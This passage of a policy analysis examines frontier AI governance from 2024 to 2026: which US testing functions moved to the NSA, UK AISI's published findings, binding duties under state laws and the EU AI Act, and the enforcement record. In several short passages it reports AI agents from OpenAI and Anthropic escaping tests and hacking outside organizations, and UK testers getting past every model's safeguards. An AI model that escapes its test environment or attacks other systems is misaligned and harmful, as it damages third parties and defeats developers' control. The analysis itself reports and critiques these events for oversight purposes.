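NIST also continues to publish methods. In August it asked for comments on a draft guide to designing AI evaluations, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). The guide may help organizations test their own systems, but it does not replace test results for particular models.

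### Which functions moved

The transfer test has to follow each function separately, because the order created some, duplicated others and left some alone.

| Function | Before June 2026 | Since June 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models' cyber capabilities | The center | NSA-led classified process, with the center also still testing in July | Possibly expanded, but unverified |
| Testing for chemical and biological misuse | The center | The center and Scale AI | Continued at least in part |
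| Deciding which models need federal review | No one | NSA's director | New |
| Coordinating the repair of software flaws | Not a task of the center | Treasury-led clearinghouse | No transfer from the center |
| Publishing results on Chinese models | The center | One known report, in July | Interrupted or sharply reduced |
| Publishing findings on American models | The center, occasionally | Comparison scores in the July report | Largely lost |
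| Publishing methods | NIST and the center | NIST | Continued |

The Treasury leads a clearinghouse in which agencies and companies find flaws in ordinary software and coordinate the patches. It did not take over model testing from the center. It does share responsibility for designing the benchmarks, but the NSA's director has the decisive role in applying them.

Cyber testing could well have grown. The NSA has expertise and classified knowledge that the center lacks, and a second group of testers may find things the first missed. It is unclear how many models the NSA is testing, or with what staff and access. The order instructed the NSA to build a process, and the White House says agencies completed the accompanying framework, but neither shows that any test has been completed.

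The public's loss is clearer. In late 2024, the institute published findings from pre-release tests of American models, but such publication has almost stopped since. The phrase "stopped publishing" overstates the loss, because most of the center's 40-plus evaluations may never have been public. Still, nobody has replaced the center as an official American source of such findings.

### The British record

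UK AISI also relies on voluntary access, so its tests could end if companies withdrew. Its results are much more visible. In December 2025, it published its Frontier AI Trends Report, which drew on tests of more than 30 models over two years. Its testers had found ways around the safeguards of every system they examined, although some systems took far more work than others. Outsiders can use a report like this to follow changes in the technology and confirm that testing took place on a substantial scale. Because the report combines many tests, they can learn less from it about whether any particular model was safe to release.

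UK AISI's work also appears in *system cards*, documents in which developers describe a model's abilities, risks and testing. According to Transformer, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI but none found by the US center.

A credit of this kind is fairly strong evidence that a testing body is working. The testers must have had access and found something real, and the company has publicly admitted that its product had a flaw. A budget or a signed agreement doesn't show any of these things.

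A missing credit is much weaker evidence, because companies write the cards and may leave out findings that are classified or covered by a confidentiality agreement. Results also depend on the type of work, since a month of trying to break safeguards will produce a list of vulnerabilities and a month of measuring hacking ability will produce scores. Transformer's comparison also covers only two cards. Anthropic released its models in the same week as the reported publication halt, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 a month later, so the halt may have affected what the companies felt able to print.

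The center seems to have the necessary skill. In September 2025, OpenAI credited it with finding two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for a user. The center could be missing from the 2026 cards because of a change in what it tests, what access it gets or what companies may disclose. To find out whether its absence is part of a trend or a coincidence, a researcher would need to read every card from the same developers over several years and record separately whether each body tested the model and whether it found anything.

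American users benefit from British findings because the flaws are in American products. But UK AISI was already testing these models before the American halt, so only additional British work would make up for the American loss. The two institutes have a memorandum on sharing research and testing. Neither the British government nor the White House has said whether it covers the NSA's classified results.

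### Measuring secret work

A halt on publication removes information about models and also the usual way of finding out whether a testing body is functioning.

Suppose a healthy testing body has an 80 percent chance of publishing something in any six months, and a hollowed-out one has a 20 percent chance. Six months of silence are then four times as likely from the hollowed-out body. By Bayes' rule, an observer who began at even odds should now put an 80 percent probability on its being hollowed out. If officials have forbidden both bodies to publish, silence is equally likely from either, and the probability stays at 50 percent. Silence from the US center in the autumn of 2026 is therefore weak evidence that it stopped testing, and equally weak evidence that testing continues as before.

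Each baseline also has limits. An observer can't compare the amount of testing with its past level, because NIST has not visibly updated the figure of 40 evaluations. Comparing it with the level the task needs isn't possible either, because outsiders don't know the threshold and so can't count the models that should go through review. An observer can compare publication with the promised level for NIST, whose 2027 budget request contains a target number of reports, but not for the NSA, which has published no such target.

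Some of the secrecy is justified. If developers can see the questions in advance, they can train a model to answer them, deliberately or not, and the score becomes meaningless. Scale AI kept DualChem's data private for this reason. A detailed account of how a model broke into a particular system could also help attackers before anyone repaired it. But these reasons apply much more to test questions and methods of attack than to the rules of the program or the names of its participants. The center's July report includes results from PortBench, a private test, which shows that a government can publish scores without giving away the test.

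Officials could also publish figures that reveal nothing technical, such as the number of models tested each quarter, the median number of days of access, and how many serious findings developers fixed before release. Outsiders could then detect a fall in activity without learning how to attack anything. Without these figures, only people inside the system can measure activity directly. Members of Congress can ask for classified briefings, and participating companies know only how their own models were tested, but neither group can easily share what it learns.

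## Binding duties in law

A company can leave a voluntary testing agreement at any time. A law is harder to escape, but a document can have legal force without obligating AI developers. Executive Order 14409, for example, binds federal agencies but not developers. A *binding duty* is a legal requirement with a named duty-holder, a required act, an enforcer and a sanction. An observer can check for these parts without first judging the document's wisdom or its drafters' intent.

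### Coding a duty

Researchers who compare legal texts usually *code* them, which means asking the same questions of each text and recording the answers in the same form. Six questions are enough here: who must act, what they must do, by when, which models the duty covers, who enforces it, and what sanction follows a breach.

Adding up the answers into a score would mislead, because a text that answers five questions exactly but has no enforcer is still only a promise. The questions about models and dates show how far a binding duty reaches. For example, a heavy penalty constrains no one today if it starts in 2035 or covers only models nobody has built.

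The table codes six American texts. "Operations" are the arithmetic steps a computer performs to train a model, and 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros.

| Text | Who must act | Required act | Which models | By when | Enforcer | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, reporting duty | Developers and owners of very large computing clusters | Report training plans, security measures and safety test results | Above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | From January 2024 until revoked on January 20, 2025 | Commerce Department | None in the order itself; penalties under the Defense Production Act |
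| Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies; developers may take part | Agencies build a testing process | Those above a classified level of cyber capability | Agencies had 60 days | None for developers | None for developers |
| Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities | Six companies | Internal controls, an internal checking team, outside audits, a board committee | "Frontier models", no threshold announced | No date announced | None announced | None announced |
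| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish model reports, report incidents | Above 10^26 operations | Since January 1, 2026; incidents within 15 days | Attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, plus registration | Above 10^26 operations | From January 1, 2027; incidents within 72 hours | Attorney general; a new state office for registration | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per later violation |
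| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | Above 10^26 operations | Registration from January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028; incidents within 72 hours | Attorney general; the state emergency agency for registration | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per later violation |

### The federal texts

The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 was binding but limited. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department what they planned to train, how they protected their model weights, and what they found when testers attacked the model to expose dangerous abilities. The duty rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. Willful refusal can bring a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. Officials could not use the duty to stop a release, however bad the test results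 were.

In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but it had not finalized the rule when President Trump took office. He revoked the order that day through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*.

The deadlines in Executive Order 14409 apply only to agencies. According to the Federal Register text, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a citizen could not have sued under it if the agencies had missed their 60-day deadline.

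The law firm Ropes & Gray nevertheless advised companies to treat the order as "voluntary today, baseline tomorrow". Once most large developers submit their models, a company that stays out may face informal pressure or damage to its reputation. Courts or customers could also start to regard participation as ordinary care. This prediction about behavior is plausible, but a developer can test it at any time by declining to participate.

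The US government can also compel a developer that is under no standing duty, as it did in June 2026 when it restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models. But when officials act case by case, developers do not know in advance what they must do, and outsiders have no fixed requirement for judging the developer or the government.

### The "morally binding" accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company promises four "layers of controls and audits":

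1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment, and that keep it from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and that problems get fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the work and receives the auditors' reports.

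Judged on content alone, the accord is respectable. Its promise about hacking responds to a real problem, since OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents hacked into other companies' systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The accord also specifically calls for a board committee, which none of the three state laws does.

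Trump called the accord "morally binding", which the coding scheme records by leaving the last two columns empty. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reported that the White House had announced no enforcement mechanism. House Speaker Mike Johnson, who presented the accord with Trump, described it as a statement of principles and voluntary commitments (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety and would name an official to oversee the agreement. Neither would make the accord enforceable unless Congress or an existing law supplied a penalty.

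How much the accord changes also depends on what the companies were doing before it. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) noted that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to, and for those steps the accord adds a presidential signature.

Defenders see the accord as a first step toward regulation. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it "a start", and its text says it "may make sense to codify these steps" later. Critics such as Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research center at Harvard, answer that only legal liability and regulation can reduce the risks. The defenders' claim is easy to check over the next year or two. If they are right, the White House should appoint the overseer, companies should name their auditors, and someone should introduce a bill containing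 the four steps.

California law may already give the accord some indirect force. It forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Under this rule, a large company could face a penalty for falsely claiming to have completed the outside audit, but not for skipping the audit and admitting it.

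### Duties that grew in the states

While national politicians were dropping the language of safety, three states passed laws on frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on September 29, 2025, seven months after Vice President Vance's speech at the Paris summit. Newsom offered the law as a blueprint for other states in the absence of a comprehensive federal law (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*). New York followed in December 2025. Illinois became the third state on July 6, 2026, and the first to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

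The laws share most of their text. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk and comply with it. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction, a model committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control. When the developer releases a model, it must summarize its risk assessments and say how involved outside evaluators were. It must also regularly send the state confidential summaries of any assessments of risks from models used inside the company.

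The requirement to comply with the framework is the most important part, because it gives legal force to the kind of promise that companies made at Seoul in 2024. A large developer that breaks its own framework now risks a penalty in California. But the company still writes the framework, and the law does little to stop it from loosening its commitments as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

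New York and Illinois are stricter than California on several points. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California but 72 hours in the other two states. All three require it to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. California requires a developer's framework to describe how the company "approaches" each topic, while the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each one. New York also creates a developer-funded office within its Department of Financial Services that can write further reporting rules without a new vote in the legislature.

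The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds an audit requirement. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. Compared with the audit in the Joint Commitment, this one has a start date, rules on independence, a public result and a fine for skipping it.

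The auditor's main task is to judge whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, including its own framework. The law does not require the auditor to assess whether the framework is strict enough to prevent a catastrophe, so a company could pass the audit with useless tests, a case of means-ends decoupling. The law reduces this risk somewhat by requiring auditors to have experience employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety. These experts may notice a useless test and recommend a better one.

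The three laws have other weaknesses that a count of statutes would miss. The theft of a model's weights is a reportable incident only if it results in death or injury, so a foreign government could steal a developer's most dangerous model and the developer might have nothing to report under that heading. Smaller companies that train frontier models must also report incidents, but the penalty clauses cover only developers above the revenue threshold. None of the laws contains a procedure for approving a model before release.

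The fines are also small for companies of this size. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue could be fined at most $1 million for a first violation in any of the three states, or 0.005 percent of its revenue. The EU's AI Act allows a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue for breaches of the duties on general-purpose models, or $600 million for the same company. Repeated violations could raise the American total, and a public lawsuit might hurt the company more than the fine.

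Even so, developers working in the United States will be bound by more legal duties in January 2027 than in January 2025. These duties reach well beyond the three states, because New York's law covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state, and companies rarely build a separate model for one state. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have in effect set a national standard.

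The transfer test gives a more mixed result for the lost federal duty. The states use the same threshold of 10^26 operations and have taken over much of the reporting on safety tests. They also make some of it public, which the 2023 order did not. But more than eleven months passed between Trump's revocation of the order and the start of California's law, and nobody has taken over the reporting of large computing clusters or of training plans before training begins. The reports now go to state emergency and financial agencies, which may pass them to federal officials but do not have to. These agencies are unlikely to have the classified knowledge needed to judge whether a test result on biological weapons is alarming.

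### Delay: the EU's high-risk rules

A legislature can weaken a duty by postponing it. The law's title, text and penalties stay the same, but nobody has to comply yet.

The EU postponed the rules in its AI Act for "high-risk" systems. These include AI used to screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or assist the police, and AI in products that already need safety checks, such as toys and elevators. The European Commission proposed the delay on November 19, 2025, as part of a *digital omnibus*, a package of amendments to several digital laws that it presented as simplification. The Commission wanted the rules to start once technical standards were ready, or by a final deadline at the latest. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates.

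| Duties | Original start | Final start | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 | 16 months later |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 | 12 months later |
| General-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | August 2, 2025 | None |
| Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models | August 2, 2026 | August 2, 2026 | None |

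Supporters describe the delay as fixing a failed timetable. The AI Act sets broad requirements, such as adequate accuracy and human oversight, and leaves the details to European standards bodies. A company that follows the official standards can presume that it complies. The standards bodies had missed their deadlines, and some member states had not yet chosen the authorities to supervise companies. If the duties had begun on time, companies would have had to guess what counted as compliance, and national regulators might have guessed differently. Large companies can more easily pay lawyers to manage that uncertainty than small ones can.

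Opponents reply that the requirements were already law and did not depend on the standards. The Commission could have issued interim guidance, or asked regulators to be lenient in the first year. Technology companies and the US government had been pressing for weaker European rules, so the missing standards may have been a convenient reason for a change that both already wanted. Postponement also gives any group that wants another delay an incentive to slow the standards down.

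The delay also lets some systems stay exempt after it ends. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin generally falls under them only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline. The original timetable would have covered a hiring tool first sold in early 2027 from the start, but under the new one, its maker can keep selling the same design after December 2027 without meeting the requirements.

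Supporters and opponents of the delay are partly answering different questions. Supporters explain why the EU acted, and the missing standards are a real reason. Opponents describe the effect, which is that people who apply for jobs or loans lose at least sixteen months of promised protection, whatever the motive. If the standards arrive and the 2027 date holds, the delay will look like a repair. A second postponement after the standards are ready would be much harder to defend on the same grounds.

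The omnibus changed little for frontier models. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, as in the original text. There are therefore good grounds for calling the omnibus a retreat if one is concerned mainly with discrimination, but few if the main concern is catastrophic risk.

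Lawmakers also used the omnibus to ban AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent. The package would register as both expansion and dismantling under Knill and colleagues' counting method.

### Narrowing: New York's amendments

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would then amend it. The amendment was introduced on January 8, 2026, and became law on March 27, according to LegiPlex (2026). It replaced the entire article that the original act had created with a new one of the same name.

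| | As passed | As finally enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty, first violation | $10 million | $1 million |
| Maximum penalty, later violations | $30 million | $3 million |
| Court orders | Attorney general could seek them | Not in the penalty section |
| Main test for coverage | More than $100 million spent on computing for training | More than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Forbidden | No such ban |
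| Size of harm covered | 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Start | 90 days after becoming law | January 1, 2027 |
| Dedicated office | None | Within the Department of Financial Services |

The amendment cut both of the original penalties, which appear in Counsel Stack's *New York § 1422* (2026), by 90 percent. The original section also let the attorney general ask a judge to order a company to stop violating the law. The final section provides only for monetary penalties, which a rich company might treat as a cost of doing business, so the loss of court orders could matter as much as the reduction in penalties.

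The ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models was the most demanding duty in the original act, because it applied to the model itself and not to documents about it. The amended act lets developers decide whether to release a model, provided that they publish the required reports and follow their own frameworks. Developers fairly complained that "unreasonable risk" was too vague for them to know in advance what a court would accept. The final version is clearer, but a company can comply with it and still release a model that the original act would have prohibited.

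Basing coverage on revenue instead of computing costs reduced the number of companies covered, as AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026) notes. The companies most likely to be excluded are young ones with rich investors and few customers, because they can train a powerful model long before they earn $500 million a year.

Other changes strengthened the act, which now covers smaller disasters and provides for an office with its own funding and the power to write rules. The amendments also brought New York's law close to California's, so companies can prepare much the same documents for both states. Aligning the two laws is a reasonable goal, but legislators chose the lower penalties when they could have pursued it with the higher ones.

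California's bill had gone through a similar process before it passed. A legislative analysis records that amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and limited some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm. Illinois legislators moved their bill's effective date from 2027 to 2028 during passage, although some duties still begin in 2027, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*.

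Whether these changes count as retreat depends on the baseline. All three laws are weaker or take effect later than the bills' earlier drafts proposed, but they are an advance on the law in force in 2024, when none of these states had such duties. New York's is the hardest to classify because the governor signed the stronger version. She signed it expecting the amendment, though, so the $10 million penalty is better treated as a promise that legislators withdrew than as a level of enforcement that New York ever had.

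### Preemption: federal attempts to override the states

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law prevails over a conflicting state law. Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all, which is called *preemption*. The state law stays in the statute books, but the state's attorney general can no longer enforce the parts Congress has overridden.

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision on July 1 by 99 votes to 1. On December 11, 2025, Trump pursued the same aim through an executive order on a national AI policy framework. It instructed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered onerous. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money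 from states with such laws.

An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. The administration needs a court to rule that the state has exceeded its powers, or Congress to pass a statute. In March 2026, the White House sent Congress recommendations for a single national standard, as Ropes & Gray recounts. By late September, Congress was still at an impasse and Trump continued to oppose federal legislation on AI safety, according to Duball. The states' duties therefore remain in place, but fear of a lawsuit or of losing federal money may already have affected bills in other states. The full effect can't be measured because there is no way to count the bills that legislators decided not to write.

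Federal preemption is not always a retreat. Companies have a legitimate interest in following one set of rules, and a federal agency could have better access to classified information than a state office. If Congress replaced the state laws with equally strict duties and an agency able to enforce them, the function would pass the transfer test. If Congress overrode the laws without replacing them, the duties in all three states would disappear at once, even though none of the three legislatures had repealed anything.

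New York and Illinois have written a comparison of state and federal duties into their laws. New York's office may accept compliance with a federal rule on reporting incidents if the rule is equivalent or stricter. Illinois accepts a federal substitute only if it also requires equivalent independent audits. Congress could still preempt these laws with something weaker, but observers can use the clauses as a standard for judging a federal bill. A bill that would fail the Illinois test lowers developers' duties, however its sponsors describe it. Executive Order 14409 and the Joint Commitment would both fail it, because neither requires a developer to report incidents.

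### Non-introduction: the British frontier AI bill

A government can also promise a duty and never propose it. In its manifesto for the July 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. After Labour won, the King's Speech of July 17, which set out the government's plans, included a commitment to seek appropriate legislation for those developers, but the accompanying list of bills had no such bill. That November, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle said he expected to legislate within the following year and make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding.

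The government had introduced no such bill by December 2026. All six columns in the coding scheme are empty. Because there is also no repeal, amendment or vote that an observer could date, this kind of weakening attracts less attention than renaming an institute, which was done in one speech.

Britain has not retreated from its past level, because its frontier developers had no such duty in 2024 and have none now. But it has delivered none of what it promised. Whether the task requires such a duty is more debatable. UK AISI already tests models under voluntary agreements, so a legal right of access might have changed little in practice so far. It would matter if a company refused testing or cut it short.

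Ministers had some reasons to wait. A law drafted in 2024 might have set thresholds or testing methods that soon went out of date, and if a medium-sized market acts alone, companies may release their models elsewhere first. *The Guardian* reported in February 2025 that ministers had also delayed the bill to stay in step with the Trump administration. None of these reasons explains why the government could not publish a draft for consultation, which would not commit it to anything and would show outsiders which duties it still intended to impose.

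## Enforcement

Britain never introduced its promised duty on frontier developers, so it has no such duty to enforce. The European Union, South Korea and California do have such duties, but a regulator can leave a duty unenforced for years without any change to the law.

### What to record

Enforcement usually happens in stages. A regulator first gains its powers, sometimes long after the duties it enforces take effect. It then demands information, opens a formal investigation, orders a company to do or stop something, and may impose a fine. Most cases end early, so a researcher should count each stage separately. A headline about "action against 30 companies" could mean that the regulator sent 30 questionnaires or imposed 30 fines.

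It is also worth recording when a breach happened, when the regulator learned of it, and when the regulator acted. A regulator that learns of a breach a year late probably has trouble detecting breaches. If it learns at once but takes a year to decide what to do, the case may be hard, the staff may be overworked, or someone may not want a decision.

### What zero means

No authority had publicly fined a developer under a frontier AI law by early December 2026. That could mean developers are complying, a grace period is running, the law doesn't cover what went wrong, or the regulator has too few staff or doesn't want to act.

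A single year without fines is weak evidence that developers are complying, as an invented example shows. In one country, developers commit ten violations a year. The regulator detects a tenth of them and fines half of those, so each violation has a 5 percent chance of ending in a fine, and about 60 percent of years pass without any. In another country, developers commit one violation a year, with a 25 percent chance of a fine, so 75 percent of years pass without any. An observer who sees one year without fines, and initially thought it equally likely to come from either country, should put the probability that it came from the country with fewer violations at only 56 percent. After five such years in a row, that probability would be about 76 percent.

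Other evidence separates the explanations much faster than waiting does.

| Reason for zero fines | What else an observer should find |
|---|---|
| Compliance | Inspections or audits that took place and turned up little |
| Grace period | A published statement that the regulator will hold off, ideally with an end date |
| No staff | Unanswered complaints, long delays, and more cases once the regulator hires |
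| No will | A known breach within the law's scope, enough staff and powers, and still no action |
| Gap in the law | A known incident, and a definition or exemption that excludes it |

Lack of will is the hardest explanation for non-enforcement to establish because an observer has to rule out most of the other explanations first. Leaked enforcement recommendations that senior officials overruled would be unusually good evidence. Regulators also settle some matters with a private warning, which leaves no enforcement action in the public record even though the company changed its behavior.

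### What pollution cases teach

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has published yearly enforcement totals for decades, and people often use them to compare presidents. The civil penalties it reported fell by 96 percent, from about $1.6 billion in fiscal 2017 to about $70 million in fiscal 2018, President Trump's first full fiscal year. The 2017 total included $1.45 billion from Volkswagen for cheating on diesel emissions tests, under a settlement the Obama administration had announced in its last weeks. Without Volkswagen, penalties fell by roughly half.

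EPA inspections fell from about 20,000 in 2012 to fewer than 11,000 in 2018. Most of that decline came under Obama, as budgets shrank and the agency shifted toward fewer, larger cases. State agencies do most of the inspecting under federal environmental laws, so the federal count doesn't measure how much inspections fell nationwide.

New lawsuits are a better guide to what an administration wants, because the administration decides whether to file them and even a very large case counts only once. The Environmental Integrity Project, an advocacy group founded by former EPA enforcement lawyers, counted 16 civil suits filed on the EPA's behalf in the first year of Trump's second term, 76 percent fewer than in Biden's first year.

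Even an accurate count of fines can fall because enforcement is working. *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) found that one additional fine against an American pulp or paper mill cut violations across the state by about two-thirds in the following year. Most of the effect came from other mills noticing that the regulator was serious. Few fines in the year after a first one may therefore reflect deterrence. Regulators have not yet issued a fine under any frontier AI law, so they cannot yet explain a lack of fines this way.

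### The record to December 2026

| Authority | Powers | Information demanded | Orders to developers | Fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, AI Act | Since August 2, 2026 | From more than 30 developers, with further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic | None public | None public |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Law in force since January 22, 2026 | Investigations generally deferred | Generally deferred | Generally deferred |
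| California, SB 53 | Since January 1, 2026 | None public | None public | None public |
| Federal Trade Commission | Long-standing consumer law | Subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic | None public | None public |
| US Commerce Department | Existing export law, used in a new way | Not the main tool | Anthropic, June 12–30, 2026 | None public |

Only one order in the table cut off users' access to a frontier model. A government department issued it under export law, in a country with no federal AI safety statute.

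#### The European Commission

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models began a year after developers' duties did. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists the main powers: demanding documents, obtaining access to a model for evaluation, requiring a developer to reduce a risk, and imposing fines. Rules for running evaluations and fining cases took effect on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. They cover matters such as the technical means of access and the appointment of independent experts.

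The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, just over three weeks after gaining its powers. Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports that more than 30 companies received them. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers in the EU, described the earlier approach as very cooperative and the new one as more demanding. Developers of the most powerful models received extra questions. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could help it find breaches that companies don't report.

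That is a fast start, but a questionnaire sent to a whole industry is more like a round of inspections than a response to 30 suspected breaches. On September 11, a Commission spokesman went further, saying the act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). "Fully enforceable" would have been more accurate, since the Commission had not ordered anyone to do anything.

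The requests that OpenAI and Anthropic received in October matter more because they concern known incidents. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model had also reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was asking how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices.

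*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could begin in December or January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. More than four months had passed since OpenAI's disclosure, though the Commission lacked enforcement powers for the first part of that time.

The Commission kept asking after the companies' first answers proved inadequate, so lack of will is a poor explanation for its zero so far. Staffing is a more serious concern. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models alone by 2030. The entire AI Office had fewer people than that in 2025. Older models also have a partial grace period until August 2027.

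The law's scope may be the most difficult obstacle. The AI Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing, so some lawyers think the Commission cannot punish them. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the Commission opened a case and lost on this point, the absence of a penalty would reflect a gap in the law. If it dropped the matter without publishing its reasons, outsiders could not tell whether the reason was a gap in the law or political caution.

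An open letter from Pour Demain and other groups, summarized by Uuk, urged the Commission to use all its powers, up to removing models from the market. It also noted that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. Written questions do little to solve this, because developers answer them with more declarations. The AI Office will reveal more about its capacity when it first evaluates a model itself than it would by sending another 30 requests.

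A search limited to the AI Act would also miss relevant cases. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X under the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, over sexually explicit images made with X's Grok tool.

#### South Korea

South Korea's lack of enforcement is the easiest to explain because the government announced it. The AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 with a grace period of at least one year. The science ministry investigates only in extremely exceptional cases, such as deaths or human rights violations, according to Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content*. The law firm Shin & Kim notes that the grace period covers corrective orders as well as fines.

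South Korea's moratorium covers investigations as well as fines, so the ministry learns little about which companies are complying. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes ministry documents describing an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". It also criticizes the government for adding "Strategy" to the name of the National AI Committee, which oversees the law. The moratorium is much better evidence of weak enforcement than the name change.

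*AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026) reported that the ministry's support desk had received 461 online inquiries by September, 212 of them about transparency duties such as labeling AI-generated content. Such confusion gives some support to the official reason for the grace period, that companies need time to prepare. The grace period can end in January 2027 at the earliest. An extension would be easier to defend if the ministry showed that the main questions still lacked answers.

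#### California and the Federal Trade Commission

California's attorney general does not appear to have sued any developer during the first eleven months of SB 53. Outsiders can't tell how much of this is due to compliance, because the law exempts incident reports from public records requests and the state doesn't have to publish its first anonymized summary until 2027.

The law's definitions also allow some serious incidents to go unreported. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another category covers models that deceive their developers, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent that escapes from a test and hacks another company might fit neither category. In that case, the attorney general would need to find another breach, such as a developer's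 failure to follow its own published framework.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation it began that summer. CBS News reported that the FTC sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios later reported that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and made similar demands at other companies. This is a notable use of power by an administration that opposes federal safety legislation, and it would not appear in a count of AI laws.

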